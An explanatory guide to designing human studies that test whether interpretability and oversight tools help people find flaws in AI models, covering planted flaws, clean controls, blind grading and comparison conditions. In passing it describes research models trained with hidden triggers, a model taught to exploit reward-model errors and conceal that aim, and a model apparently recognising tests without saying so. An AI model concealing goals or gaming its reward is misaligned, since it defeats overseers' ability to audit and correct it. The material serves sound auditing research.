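# Designing Human-Subject Studies of Interpretability and Oversight Tools

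## What a study of an oversight tool has to show

In a human-subject study of an interpretability or oversight tool, people search AI models or their output for flaws. They do some of the searching with the tool and some without it, and the researchers compare the results. The methods come largely from psychology and clinical medicine, which have long practice in separating the effect of a treatment from what would have happened anyway.

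Interpretability tools give people information about how a model arrives at its output. The most familiar kind is the feature highlight, which marks the parts of an input that most affected the output. For example, when an image classifier labels a photograph "lorikeet", a heatmap can show which pixels counted for or against that label. Other tools show similar information in a bar chart, such as how strongly each of a student's grades pushed a model towards predicting that the student will drop out.

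A newer group of tools works with activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes internally while it processes text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of language models built at the AI company Anthropic. One turns an activation into a short passage of English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that passage alone. Training rewards the pair for coming close to the original numbers. This reward doesn't require the passage to be true or even readable. The researchers keep the passages readable by first training both models on ordinary text summaries, and they warn that the passages sometimes contain false details.

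Oversight tools help a person judge a model's work from the outside. A second AI may critique an answer or check its facts, or two AIs may debate, each arguing for a different answer, and the person decides. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two human studies of such tools. One compared open consultation with an AI model against a presentation of opposing arguments. The other let participants check the model's output on the internet, and compared consultation alone with consultation plus guidance from the model on what to look up.

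### The claim, and two poor ways of settling it

The case for all these tools rests on the claim that people will find more of what is wrong with a model if they use the tool. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, summarised the promise that explanations would help developers notice when a model relies on an accidental pattern in its data, and help experts in a field judge when to follow a prediction and when to ignore it. The need for such tools has become more pressing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that as models grow more capable, more of their reasoning happens internally and never appears in the text, so people who read only the text may catch fewer problems.

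Little of the evidence for the newest tools comes from human users. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their tool's descriptions helped in a safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6 by pointing to cases in which the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested without saying so. They support the tool with case studies like this one and with trials in which AI agents did the auditing. Results are mixed even for agents. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from three such tools on naturally occurring behaviours.

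Asking users whether a tool helps can be misleading, because they may prefer the version that lets more errors through. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), participants looked at photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI, sometimes wrong, recommended an answer, and 65 people also saw two kinds of explanation. One kind listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised, and the other showed four plates that the AI treated as similar. When asked to choose, 63% preferred the ingredient lists, and 65% said they trusted that version more. The two kinds served people about equally well when the AI was right. When it was wrong, people answered correctly 48% of the time with the ingredient lists and 63% of the time with the similar plates.

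Chen and Talwalkar describe the same split in a document-matching task, a stand-in for assigning reviewers to scientific papers. Most participants who saw highlights from popular explanation methods believed the highlights helped, but they made worse decisions than participants who saw only the model's score. In a separate study, professional fraud analysts did no better with explanations than without them. People also cannot reliably tell whether they have looked hard enough. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people supervise a coding agent and found that they were often highly confident while missing defects that the available checks did not flag.

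Developers also rely on technical scores, which a computer can calculate without any participants. A common one for heatmaps is the pointing game, in which a heatmap scores a hit if its hottest point falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared this score and two related ones with people's performance. They had 320 members of the public judge whether an image classifier's labels were correct, some with heatmaps and some with other aids, and calculated the correlation between each heatmap's score and users' accuracy (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect positive one). The highest correlation was 0.22, for one heatmap method on everyday images. For every other combination of method and image set, the values lay between −0.12 and 0.07. People often judged a label correctly even though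 the heatmap had missed the object. These results give no reason to trust the scores as a substitute for testing people. However, they cover only images that the classifier had labelled correctly, so they leave open how the scores relate to catching errors, which is what an overseer cares about.

Text descriptions of activations also have a technical score, which measures how closely the second model can rebuild the original numbers. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tracked this score and a set of practical tests during training. At first everything improved. Later the rebuilding kept improving while the descriptions became worse at revealing, for example, the period in which a book excerpt was written. They suggest that longer training may crowd out information that is useful to an auditor but contributes little to rebuilding the numbers.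 AI judges did the grading, so the result is not direct evidence about human readers, but it does show that a tool's own score can rise while the tool becomes less useful for a particular job.

### How rarely anyone tests the claim on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a professional librarian to collect 18,254 papers from explainable AI, the field that produces heatmaps and similar tools. Only 253 contained terms that suggested an evaluation with people. The researchers checked those 253 by hand and found some form of human study in 128, or 0.7% of the collection.

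That figure is almost certainly too low. The search covered titles and abstracts, and it looked for words such as "human" or "user" next to words such as "test", "trial" or "evaluation". The word "study" was not on the list, so a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study" would have slipped through. Suh and colleagues point out that even if they were off by a factor of ten, the share would be only 7%. They also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one paper in five had tested its method on users. One in five may well be nearer the truth for the more careful part of the field, and it still leaves most methods untested. (Some papers need no such test, as when scientists use an explanation to discover a principle that they can then check directly.)

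Existing human studies are often weak. Many of the 128 papers only asked people whether they thought the method was explainable, which again measures whether they liked it, and 13 did not report how many people took part. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) had already complained in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* that researchers often assume interpretability without evaluating it.

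### The parts of an experiment

As a running example, suppose that a laboratory has built a tool that describes a model's internal activity in plain English, and wants to know whether reviewers find more flaws with it. The laboratory recruits 24 reviewers and prepares eight models. Its engineers deliberately put one flaw, called a planted flaw, into each model so that they know the right answer. They split the models into two sets of four, because anyone who works both with and without the tool needs different models for each and cannot search afresh for a flaw they have already found. Reviewers get 30 minutes per model. A sample of 24 is fairly small but ordinary for this kind of study. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) reports an average of 34.5 users per study.

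The participants are the reviewers, who look for flaws. Each of the eight models is an item; in other studies, an item might be a single answer or a medical case. The condition is what a participant gets for an item, here either the tool or no tool. The find rate is the share of flaws that participants identify correctly. Because this example is invented, we can set the true find rates at 30% without the tool and 50% with it. In a real study, researchers don't know these rates in advance.

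The tool effect is the difference in outcome that having the tool makes, all else equal:

tool effect = find rate with the tool − find rate without it = 50% − 30% = 20 percentage points

Nobody can observe this difference for one reviewer and one model, because in any given half hour the reviewer either had the tool or did not. A study can only compare averages over many searches, and it needs a way to keep all else equal on average. If reviewers could choose for themselves, the most experienced might be the first to pick up the tool, and the effect of their skill would be mistaken for an effect of the tool. Random assignment prevents this by having a coin toss or its computer equivalent, rather than the reviewers or researchers, decide who works in which condition. The groups will still differ somewhat, but only by chance, and researchers can use statistical methods to estimate how large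 a difference chance alone is likely to produce.

Before any of this, the laboratory has to settle its estimand, the exact quantity the study will estimate. This could be the average difference, in percentage points, between the share of planted flaws that reviewers like these find in 30 minutes with access to the tool and the share they find in 30 minutes without it, over models like these eight. "Whether the tool works" is too vague. Even changing one phrase in the definition can change the answer. In the experiment with the meals, the two kinds of explanation had about the same results over all recommendations but differed by 15 points over the wrong ones.

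The words "with access to" matter as well, since people may have a tool and barely look at it. In the online study *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), participants predicted whether students would drop out of university, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. One of the explanations contained a hidden instruction to pick the wrong option. Of the participants who passed a standard attention check, 87% missed it, and in 44.8% of cases people spent less than five seconds on the explanation. Missing the instruction was partly understandable, because it was in the easiest task, where the AI agreed with what everyone had already chosen. Still, the effect of having an explanation and the effect of reading one are clearly different quantities. A laboratory deciding whether to give its reviewers the tool mostly needs to know the effect of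 having it, even if some reviewers only skim, while the people who write the tool's descriptions may care more about the effect of reading them.

In a parallel-group design, each participant works in one condition. Twelve randomly chosen reviewers examine all eight models with the tool, and the other 12 examine them without it. In a crossover design, each participant works in every condition, in random order, so all 24 reviewers search one set of four models with the tool and the other set without it. Both designs produce 96 searches with the tool and 96 without. At the true rates, reviewers would be expected to find 48 flaws with the tool and about 29 without it.

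The parallel-group design compares different people, so the result shifts if several of the best reviewers happen to land in the same group. The crossover design compares each reviewer's work under both conditions, which removes most of the effect of differences in skill between reviewers. But it risks carryover, where an earlier condition affects work done in a later one.

Published studies use both between-subjects comparisons, in which each participant gets only one condition, and within-subjects comparisons, in which each participant gets more than one. *PatchLens* (2026) compared two interactive tools for teaching people how language models work, and gave each participant only one of them to keep knowledge from passing between conditions. Nguyen and colleagues also kept each user to a single kind of explanation, reasoning that switching would complicate the training and make the task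 harder. Buçinca and colleagues combined the two designs. They divided people among no AI, an AI without explanations and an AI with explanations, and everyone in the last group saw both kinds of explanation, one in each half of the session.

Even with a true effect of 20 points, the laboratory could reach the wrong conclusion. Reviewers may learn as they go, from practice or from the tool. One set of four models may contain flaws that are harder to find than those in the other. The flaws may be so hard that hardly anyone finds one in 30 minutes, which would leave scores near the minimum. And 24 people, or eight models, may be too few.

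## Flaws with known answers, and how to score the search for them

If the laboratory in the running example gave reviewers ordinary models instead of models with planted flaws, its engineers would have to work out whether each reported problem was real. When a reviewer reported nothing, the engineers could not tell whether the reviewer had missed a flaw or the model had none. They also could not calculate a find rate, because nobody knows how many natural flaws a model has.

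In some studies, researchers must also decide what counts as a flaw. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) point out in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that researchers studying unfair outputs must first choose a standard of fairness, since the same output may be an error under one standard and acceptable under another.

### How to plant a flaw

The simplest way to plant a known flaw is to corrupt the training data. Engineers can mislabel some of the examples, so that a classifier learns to call some beagles pugs. They can also add a spurious cue, a detail that appears with the right answer in training but has nothing to do with it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, put every bird in their training photographs against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. They then tested the classifier on skies and forests without animals, and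 it sorted these into "bird" and "dog" with 97% accuracy. Every study needs a check that the model learned the planted flaw, or people may search for one that isn't there.

A model with a hidden trigger behaves normally until something specific appears in the input. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to bring up submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. A "model organism", named after the fruit flies and mice used in biology, is a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw in order to study it. The check must confirm both that the behaviour appears with the trigger and that it does not appear without it. The three behaviours planted in the study appeared, on average, in 0.14% of responses to unrelated prompts.

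Hidden objectives take more work, because one goal has to lie behind many separate behaviours. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models, the AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during training, have 52 errors, all of them invented. One was that reward models give high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. The researchers then trained Claude to exploit 47 of the errors. It also began to exploit errors outside the 47, which is good evidence that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just a collection of habits. Finally, they trained it never to admit this aim.

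### What planting costs in realism

A planted flaw can be much stronger than a natural one. Adebayo and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the training images in their technical tests, but randomised all the labels for the model they showed to people. A classifier trained on random labels learns nothing about dog breeds, so anyone who can recognise a pug can see that something is wrong. People's success in rejecting this model is very weak evidence that they would notice an ordinary batch of labelling mistakes.

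Even flaws of equal strength can differ in how easy they are to find. Szablewski and colleagues planted the same behaviours by several methods, adjusting the training so that the models showed them about equally often. An AI investigator then tried to identify each behaviour with an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. It succeeded 41.1% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour directly, 16.3% on models that had learned it by imitating the answers of such a model, and 10.8% on models where the researchers had worked the behaviour into an ordinary stage of training. This last method is probably closer to how natural flaws arise.

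How a behaviour is planted can also change how helpful a tool appears. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours in 56 models, using either documents that described the behaviour or conversations that demonstrated it. Here too, an AI agent did the searching. In document-trained models that had received the milder of two kinds of training against confession, access to an interpretability tool raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, averaged over five tools. In conversation-trained models, access made almost no difference.

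Planting a flaw can make it too easy to find, but it can also damage the model in ways that hide the flaw, as Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism*. One set of models, trained to answer car-buying questions with only yes or no, gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision, so an auditor lost an obvious source of clues. In 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues' collection, a simple tool for reading activations tended to reveal the flaw more clearly when the model had kept more of its general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76).

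Planted flaws are usually easier to describe, too. Most begin as a sentence an engineer wrote down, and a reviewer who writes the same thing is right. A natural flaw may be a loose tendency that two careful people would describe differently. Karvonen and colleagues, whose tools gave no benefit on natural behaviours, consider it unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. The running example should therefore use at least two methods of planting, with flaws of similar strength, and the laboratory should check whether the tool effect holds for each method.

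Researchers also have to decide how noticeable the flaw should be, which is easier to control with artificial images. For *Two4Two*, Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021) wrote a program that draws two abstract animals out of blocks, Peaky, with its arms further in, and Stretchy, with its arms further out. Nobody has prior knowledge of these animals, whereas some participants in an earlier study with photographs reasoned from what they knew about riding equipment. Schuessler and colleagues made the arm positions slightly ambiguous, so that other cues would help a classifier, and then linked colour and rotation to the type of animal.

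Thirty people studied a grid of 150 images, sorted by the classifier's score, and judged statements about what the classifier relied on. While 83% correctly confirmed that it relied on arm position, only 43% noticed the colour bias and 47% the rotation bias. Most participants rejected the two false statements (90% and 83%), so they were not just agreeing with whatever they read. They had no explanation tool beyond the sorted images, and about half found the colour and rotation biases, so a tool could either raise or lower the detection rate for these flaws.

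### What to measure

Asking reviewers to name the flaw in their own words comes closest to a real audit. Guessing the right answer by luck is almost impossible, but somebody has to grade the answers, and scores depend on how many guesses are allowed. Sheshadri and colleagues allowed their agent ten guesses and counted a success if any was right. People graded this way would score higher than people allowed one guess, even if they understood the model no better.

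Choosing the flaw from a list removes the grading problem, and some studies of hidden triggers do it this way. However, the list tells people what to look for, and some of them will guess correctly. Suppose that reviewers in the running example pick from four options, that 30% know the answer without the tool and 50% know it with the tool, and that everyone else guesses:

without the tool: 30% + 70% ÷ 4 = 47.5%

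with the tool: 50% + 50% ÷ 4 = 62.5%

The measured difference is now 15 points, although the difference in knowledge is still 20.

Time to discovery can reveal a tool's benefit even when every reviewer eventually finds the flaw. But reviewers who never find it have no time to report, so an average of the recorded times can mislead. Suppose a reviewer has 30 minutes to look for each of five flaws. Without the tool, the reviewer finds the three easy flaws in 12 minutes each and misses the two hard ones. With the tool, the same reviewer finds the easy flaws in 10 minutes each and the hard ones in 25 minutes each. The average time per find rises from 12 minutes to 16, although the tool helped with every flaw. It is better to record the failures as "more than 30 minutes" and compare the share of flaws found by each point in the session.

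Reviewers' confidence is worth recording, but not as a substitute for accuracy. It is useful to compare how confident they are when they are right with how confident they are when they are wrong. If a tool raises both by the same amount, it has made reviewers more confident but no better at judging when they are right.

Finally, reviewers can accept or reject the model, or rate how acceptable it is on a scale. This resembles the decision an organisation makes before releasing a model. But reviewers can be right for the wrong reason, so a study should also ask for their reasons.

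Whatever the measure, participants have to do the task that the tool is for. Researchers often use an easier proxy task instead, such as predicting what the AI will say. Buçinca and colleagues also ran their experiment on the fat content of meals this way. They told 183 people the true fat content, showed them the explanation and asked what the AI would decide. Participants were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation. When the explanation contained mistakes, accuracy was 40% with the similar plates and 41% with the ingredient lists. These results did not predict the 15-point gap that appeared when people judged the meals themselves and the AI's recommendation was wrong.

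The ratings were also misleading. In the proxy task, 62% preferred the similar plates, while in the real task most people preferred the ingredient lists. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the proxy task forces people to study the explanation, which they can skip when making their own decisions. When 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar plates, as in the proxy task. A laboratory that wants to hear its reviewers' reasoning should probably collect it in separate sessions.

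### Why some models must be clean

All eight models in the running example contain a flaw. This is a weakness in the design, because a reviewer who rejects every model will look perfect, and so will a tool that makes every model look suspicious. The study also needs clean models, which have no planted flaws.

Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people, most of whom reported some experience with machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs, the model's predicted breeds, and heatmaps made by one of three methods (Gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients). They then rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely". The study included a normal model, one trained on random labels, one whose last layer the researchers had reset, one facing breeds it had never seen, and one that had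 learned to rely on backgrounds, such as snow behind every Great Pyrenees.

People rejected the models with random labels, a reset layer or unfamiliar breeds mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong, and the heatmaps played little part. The heatmaps mattered more for the model that relied on backgrounds, since its test photographs had the same backgrounds as its training photographs and its predictions would mostly have looked right. People were unsure about this model. Its median rating was 2 with Gradient and SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients, and some participants recommended selling it. Most said that the heatmap had not highlighted what they expected, but they did not firmly reject the model. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may have relied on the predictions because they already knew the breeds, and might behave differently in an unfamiliar field.

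The normal model makes these ratings much more informative:

| Heatmap method | Mean rating, normal model | Mean rating, model relying on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With Integrated Gradients, people rated the flawed model slightly higher than the normal one. The difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that they could tell the two apart. Without the normal model for comparison, a researcher might have mistaken the flawed model's middling rating of 3.05 for a sign that people were being suitably cautious.

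Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, gives a way to put a number on this. Langer and colleagues recommend it for research on human oversight because it separates sensitivity, how well people can tell flawed from sound, from response bias, how readily they report a flaw. A hit is a flawed model that the reviewer rejects, and a false alarm is a clean model that the reviewer rejects. Suppose that two reviewers each take a quick look at 40 models, half of them flawed:

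| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (20 flawed models) | 16 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| False alarms (20 clean models) | 2 (10%) | 10 (50%) |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.12 | 0.84 |

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is calculated from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) = 0, while z(80%) = 0.84 and z(10%) = −1.28. This gives

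reviewer A: d′ = 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12

reviewer B: d′ = 0.84 − 0 = 0.84

A d′ of zero means the reviewer rejects clean models as often as flawed ones. The two reviewers caught the same number of flaws, but A is far better at telling flawed models from clean ones, and B caught as many only by rejecting more models of both kinds. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite z value. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, so zero false alarms in 20 becomes 0.5 in 21, or 2.4%. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas for this and other kinds of task.

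An experiment with AI overseers shows what a study can miss without clean items. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the customer's requirements. Some recommendations came with an account of how carefully the recommender had supposedly checked them. The overseers caught at least 99% of the errors with or without such an account. But when the reviews offered as evidence did not say which restaurant they described, false alarms rose from 39% with no account to 60% with the most detailed one. If every recommendation had been wrong, the accounts would have seemed to make no difference. No people took part, so the figures may not carry over to human reviewers.

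A clean model, one without a planted flaw, may still have a natural flaw, so someone should check the reports on clean models before counting them as false alarms. Clean models should also get a similar amount of extra training on harmless data, or reviewers may learn to recognise the traces of retraining instead of the flaw. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) lets an AI auditor answer that a model has no hidden behaviour, but the prompt also asks it to commit to the most likely one "even if the evidence is weak". Instructions like that would push human reviewers towards more hits and more false alarms, so reviewers need the same wording with and without the tool.

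### Grading answers without knowing who had the tool

Suppose the planted flaw is "praises any business plan if the user has already invested in it", and a reviewer writes "the model flatters people". A grader who hopes the tool works may be more likely to count this as finding the flaw if the reviewer had the tool. Blind grading, in which graders don't know which reviewers had the tool, prevents this.

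The laboratory should write its marking rules before it sees any answers, including how to mark a half-right answer like this one. Once the answers are in, someone who is not a grader removes names and any mention of the tool, and shuffles the answers from both conditions together. Each grader sees only the true description of the flaw and the reviewer's answer. The wording may still reveal the condition, for instance if reviewers borrow phrases from the tool. It's worth asking the graders to guess the condition and checking whether they do better than chance.

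Two people should grade at least some of the answers independently. When Chen and colleagues sorted their overseers' reasons for rejecting good recommendations, two annotators who did not know the condition classified 103 of the reasons. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.87, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers discarded a third set of labels because it was too similar to another to count as independent.

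### What four teams can show

Anthropic used a model with a hidden objective as the target in a blind auditing game. One group of researchers trained the model, and four teams investigated it without knowing what was wrong. After a period of open exploration, each team learned of one odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. To succeed, a team had to say that the model exploited errors in reward models and identify the 52 errors. A team would be unlikely to meet this standard by luck.

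Three of the four teams succeeded, which shows that skilled people can uncover an objective that a model has learned to conceal, at least when the objective has left traces like these. The researchers could also watch closely how the teams worked, which is a good way to choose tools for a proper experiment.

We cannot tell from the game how much any tool contributed. The one team that failed was also the only one without access to the training data, and the successful teams made their breakthrough by finding the documents about reward models in that data. Access very plausibly made the difference. But if one team was going to fail regardless of access, there was still a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without the data. The teams also differed in their members and methods, and all of them examined the same model with the same flaw. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions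 from how the teams compared.

The fastest success came from a single researcher, who found the crucial documents in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into features that people can often interpret. A much simpler tool would have worked for this task. Anthropic later ran an ordinary search of the training data for passages close in meaning to the researcher's prompt, and it found the same kind of documents just as well. The autoencoder did help with a harder problem, linking a particular chocolate-laced recipe to the model's knowledge of reward models, where the ordinary search returned only more recipes.

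## What the tool is compared with, and who uses it

A tool's measured effect depends as much on what it is compared with as on the tool itself. The sparse autoencoder in Anthropic's auditing game would look very useful compared with having no way to search the data, but compared with an ordinary text search, it added nothing to finding the documents.

So far, the laboratory in the running example has said only that half of the searches happen "without the tool". Reviewers could have several different things in its place, and each comparison supports a different claim:

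| What reviewers get instead of the tool | What a higher find rate with the tool would show |
|---|---|
| A note on the model's purpose, but no model | The model's outputs and the tool together tell reviewers something |
| The model's outputs | The tool adds to what reviewers can learn by questioning the model |
| The outputs and a cheap rival, such as a text search | The tool is better than the cheap alternative |
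| The outputs and a sham that looks like the tool | The tool's content helps, and not just the presence of a tool |
| The outputs and the tool's information as fixed text | Being able to query the tool helps, beyond the information |

### No model, or only its outputs

People who get a model's predictions with an explanation may do better than people who get nothing, simply because the predictions are good. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) designed the experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* to separate the effect of the predictions from the effect of how the model is presented. Members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a model that multiplied features such as floor area by fixed weights and added up the results. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either the weights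 or only the predicted price, which made four versions. A fifth group had no model. All four versions gave the same predictions for the same apartments, so any difference between the groups using them had to come from the presentation or from chance.

The four experiments had 3,800 participants in total. In the first, the last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow its good predictions significantly more closely, and people who saw the weights were less likely to correct the two bad ones. If the experiment had measured only how well people guessed the model's predictions, the transparent version would have looked like a success.

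Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd layouts. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and the transparent model's disadvantage essentially disappeared for those participants. Because small additions like this can change the result, if the laboratory's tool screen reminds reviewers to try unusual prompts, reviewers without the tool need the same reminder. Otherwise, the study will partly measure the effect of the reminder.

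In studies of most oversight tools, the comparison group should at least see the AI's outputs, because reviewers would have those even without the tool. If the tool itself proposes answers, the AI working alone is another comparison. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users*, tested heatmaps by having people do the same task with and without them. They showed online workers a photograph and its correct label, told them that an image classifier had mislabeled it, and asked them to pick the classifier's label from five options. Workers in the heatmap condition also saw five heatmaps for each photograph, made by three methods.

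Workers picked the right option 73% of the time with the heatmaps and 81% of the time without them. Most had worked in both conditions, and the two conditions used different photographs, so Shen and Huang ran a stricter second experiment in which both conditions used the same 200 photographs and nobody worked in more than one. Accuracy was again lower with the heatmaps, at 63% compared with 73% without them. The experiments involved 150 workers altogether.

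In the second experiment, workers scored 18 points lower with heatmaps when the classifier had confused two similar-looking things. They also scored 18 points lower when it had relied on the background, such as by labelling a bathroom "shower curtain", even though heatmaps are supposed to expose exactly this kind of reliance. Workers did slightly better with heatmaps when the classifier had used only part of an object or had labelled the wrong object, but those gains may be due to chance. Everyone in the heatmap condition saw all five pictures at once, so a single well-chosen heatmap might have worked better.

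### A cheap rival

A tool can help people more than a model's outputs alone and still not be worth building, if something simpler works as well. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested feature visualisation, a popular technique that generates a synthetic image to activate one part of an image classifier as strongly as possible. Researchers treat the image as a picture of what that part detects. The baseline was ordinary photographs that also activated the part strongly, and these explained its activations better than the synthetic images did.

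Ten participants looked at reference images of one kind or the other and chose which of two new photographs would activate the same part of the classifier. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with natural ones. With no reference images they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. The effect of the synthetic images therefore depends on the comparison:

compared with no images: 82% − about 50% = about 32 percentage points

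compared with natural images: 82% − 92% = −10 percentage points

People learn something about the classifier from synthetic images, but they learn more from a collection of photographs. They were also about 3.7 seconds faster with the photographs, so the extra accuracy did not come from taking more time. A second experiment, with 23 people, gave the same ranking, even when participants saw only one reference image instead of nine.

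The comparison might seem to favor natural reference images unfairly, since the new photographs were natural too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a classifier handles natural images, which is a good answer for most oversight work. A more serious limitation is that one of the two new photographs activated the part very strongly and the other hardly at all. The gap could be larger or smaller for photographs with more similar activations.

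A tool should be compared with a strong alternative, because beating a weak one means little. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) compares ASQ-IT, a tool that lets people query an AI agent's behaviour, with HIGHLIGHTS, which produces a fixed video summary, on the task of finding the agent's faults. The researchers chose HIGHLIGHTS partly because earlier work had shown that it helped people, and partly because both tools produce video. For comparison, the laboratory in the running example could give its reviewers a list of the model's strangest answers, which would take very little effort to make.

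### A sham explanation

Reviewers who receive an impressive new tool may search harder, or trust the model more, whatever the tool shows them. Drug trials control for a similar effect with a placebo. The equivalent here is a sham explanation, which looks like the tool's output but contains no information about the model. For instance, the laboratory could show reviewers descriptions of a different model's activity. If reviewers did as well with these as with the real descriptions, it would be hard to attribute any benefit of the tool to the content of the real ones.

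Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) surveyed 197 data scientists for *Interpreting Interpretability*. Participants were given charts from one of two widely used tools and judged a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. About half saw the real charts. The others saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important.

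People who saw the scrambled charts were less confident than those who saw the real ones that the model was reasonable, so they had taken in at least some of the content. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how many people voiced suspicions about the model, the data or the tool, or in how ready they thought the model was for release, which is the question that matters most in practice.

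Scrambled charts also mislead people, so they are an imperfect placebo. Suppose reviewers find 50% of flaws with the real tool, 30% with no tool and 20% with a misleading sham. The real tool beats the sham by 30 points, but 10 of those points exist only because the sham made reviewers worse. A study with a sham therefore also needs a condition in which participants see only the outputs. Participants should agree in advance that some of the material may be false, and the researchers should tell them afterwards what was real.

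### The same information with less interaction

Interactive tools usually give people more information as well as more control, and either could explain a better result. For example, someone who can request new clips of an agent may watch more of its behaviour than someone with a fixed summary. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) set out to equalise the information. In a laboratory in Karlsruhe, 64 students from technical subjects had 30 minutes to work out how a set of unnamed features affected a model's decisions. They could request as many counterfactuals as they liked, each an example of a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision.

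Sliders determined which features the counterfactuals were likely to change. One group had fixed slider settings, another had settings that the computer changed at random, and a third set the sliders themselves. People who controlled the sliders explored the most, with an average activity score of 124 against 63 for those with fixed settings, and they reported the most frustration. They did not understand the model better, as average scores on a test of understanding were 7.7 out of 10 with fixed settings, 7.7 with random ones and 7.4 with full control. People with fixed settings were the most likely to believe they understood the algorithm.

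People with fixed settings had less information, because they could not see what happened when the generator left a feature out. That should have put them at a disadvantage, which makes their good scores more striking. But each group had only about 21 people. A rough calculation from the reported averages and spreads puts the effect of full control, compared with fixed settings, between a loss of 1.2 points and a gain of 0.6. The study provides no evidence that control helps, but it can't rule out a modest benefit.

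Suppose the laboratory's tool lets reviewers ask questions about a model's activations. To separate the effect of choosing the questions from the effect of seeing the answers, the laboratory could give some reviewers a record of the questions and answers from another reviewer's session. Both reviewers would get the same information, but only one would have chosen what to ask. Psychologists call this a yoked control.

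### Equal time, training and pay

Reading a tool's output takes time. If reviewers in the running example have 30 minutes per model in both conditions, the find rate reflects what they gain from the tool minus what they lose by spending less time on the model itself, which is probably what an employer wants to know. If reviewers with the tool may take longer, the study should at least report how long reviews took and the number of flaws found per hour.

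Payment can also affect the groups differently. Shen and Huang paid five cents per photograph, so a worker who studied five heatmaps before answering would have earned less per minute than one who had none to study. This may have encouraged people to rush. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid everyone in their first experiment a flat $2.50, and Kölmel and colleagues paid €12 for a session of about an hour. A flat fee for a session of fixed length gives participants little reason to hurry in either condition.

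Training is harder to equalise, because reviewers can also learn about flaws from a lesson on the tool. If the laboratory demonstrates its tool on a model with a hidden trigger, reviewers learn that hidden triggers exist, which would help them with or without the tool. Everyone should therefore get the same lesson on flaws. While some reviewers learn to operate the tool, the others should spend as long practising on the ordinary interface, because practice alone can improve results. Kölmel and colleagues gave every group the same tutorial except for the part about the sliders.

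Researchers can rarely hide from participants whether they have the tool, but they can more easily influence what participants expect from it. Some of the data scientists Kaur and colleagues interviewed trusted a tool because it was public and popular, and one reasoned that it "must be doing something right". The laboratory can give its interfaces neutral names, avoid saying which one it built, and tell reviewers only that it is comparing ways to examine models.

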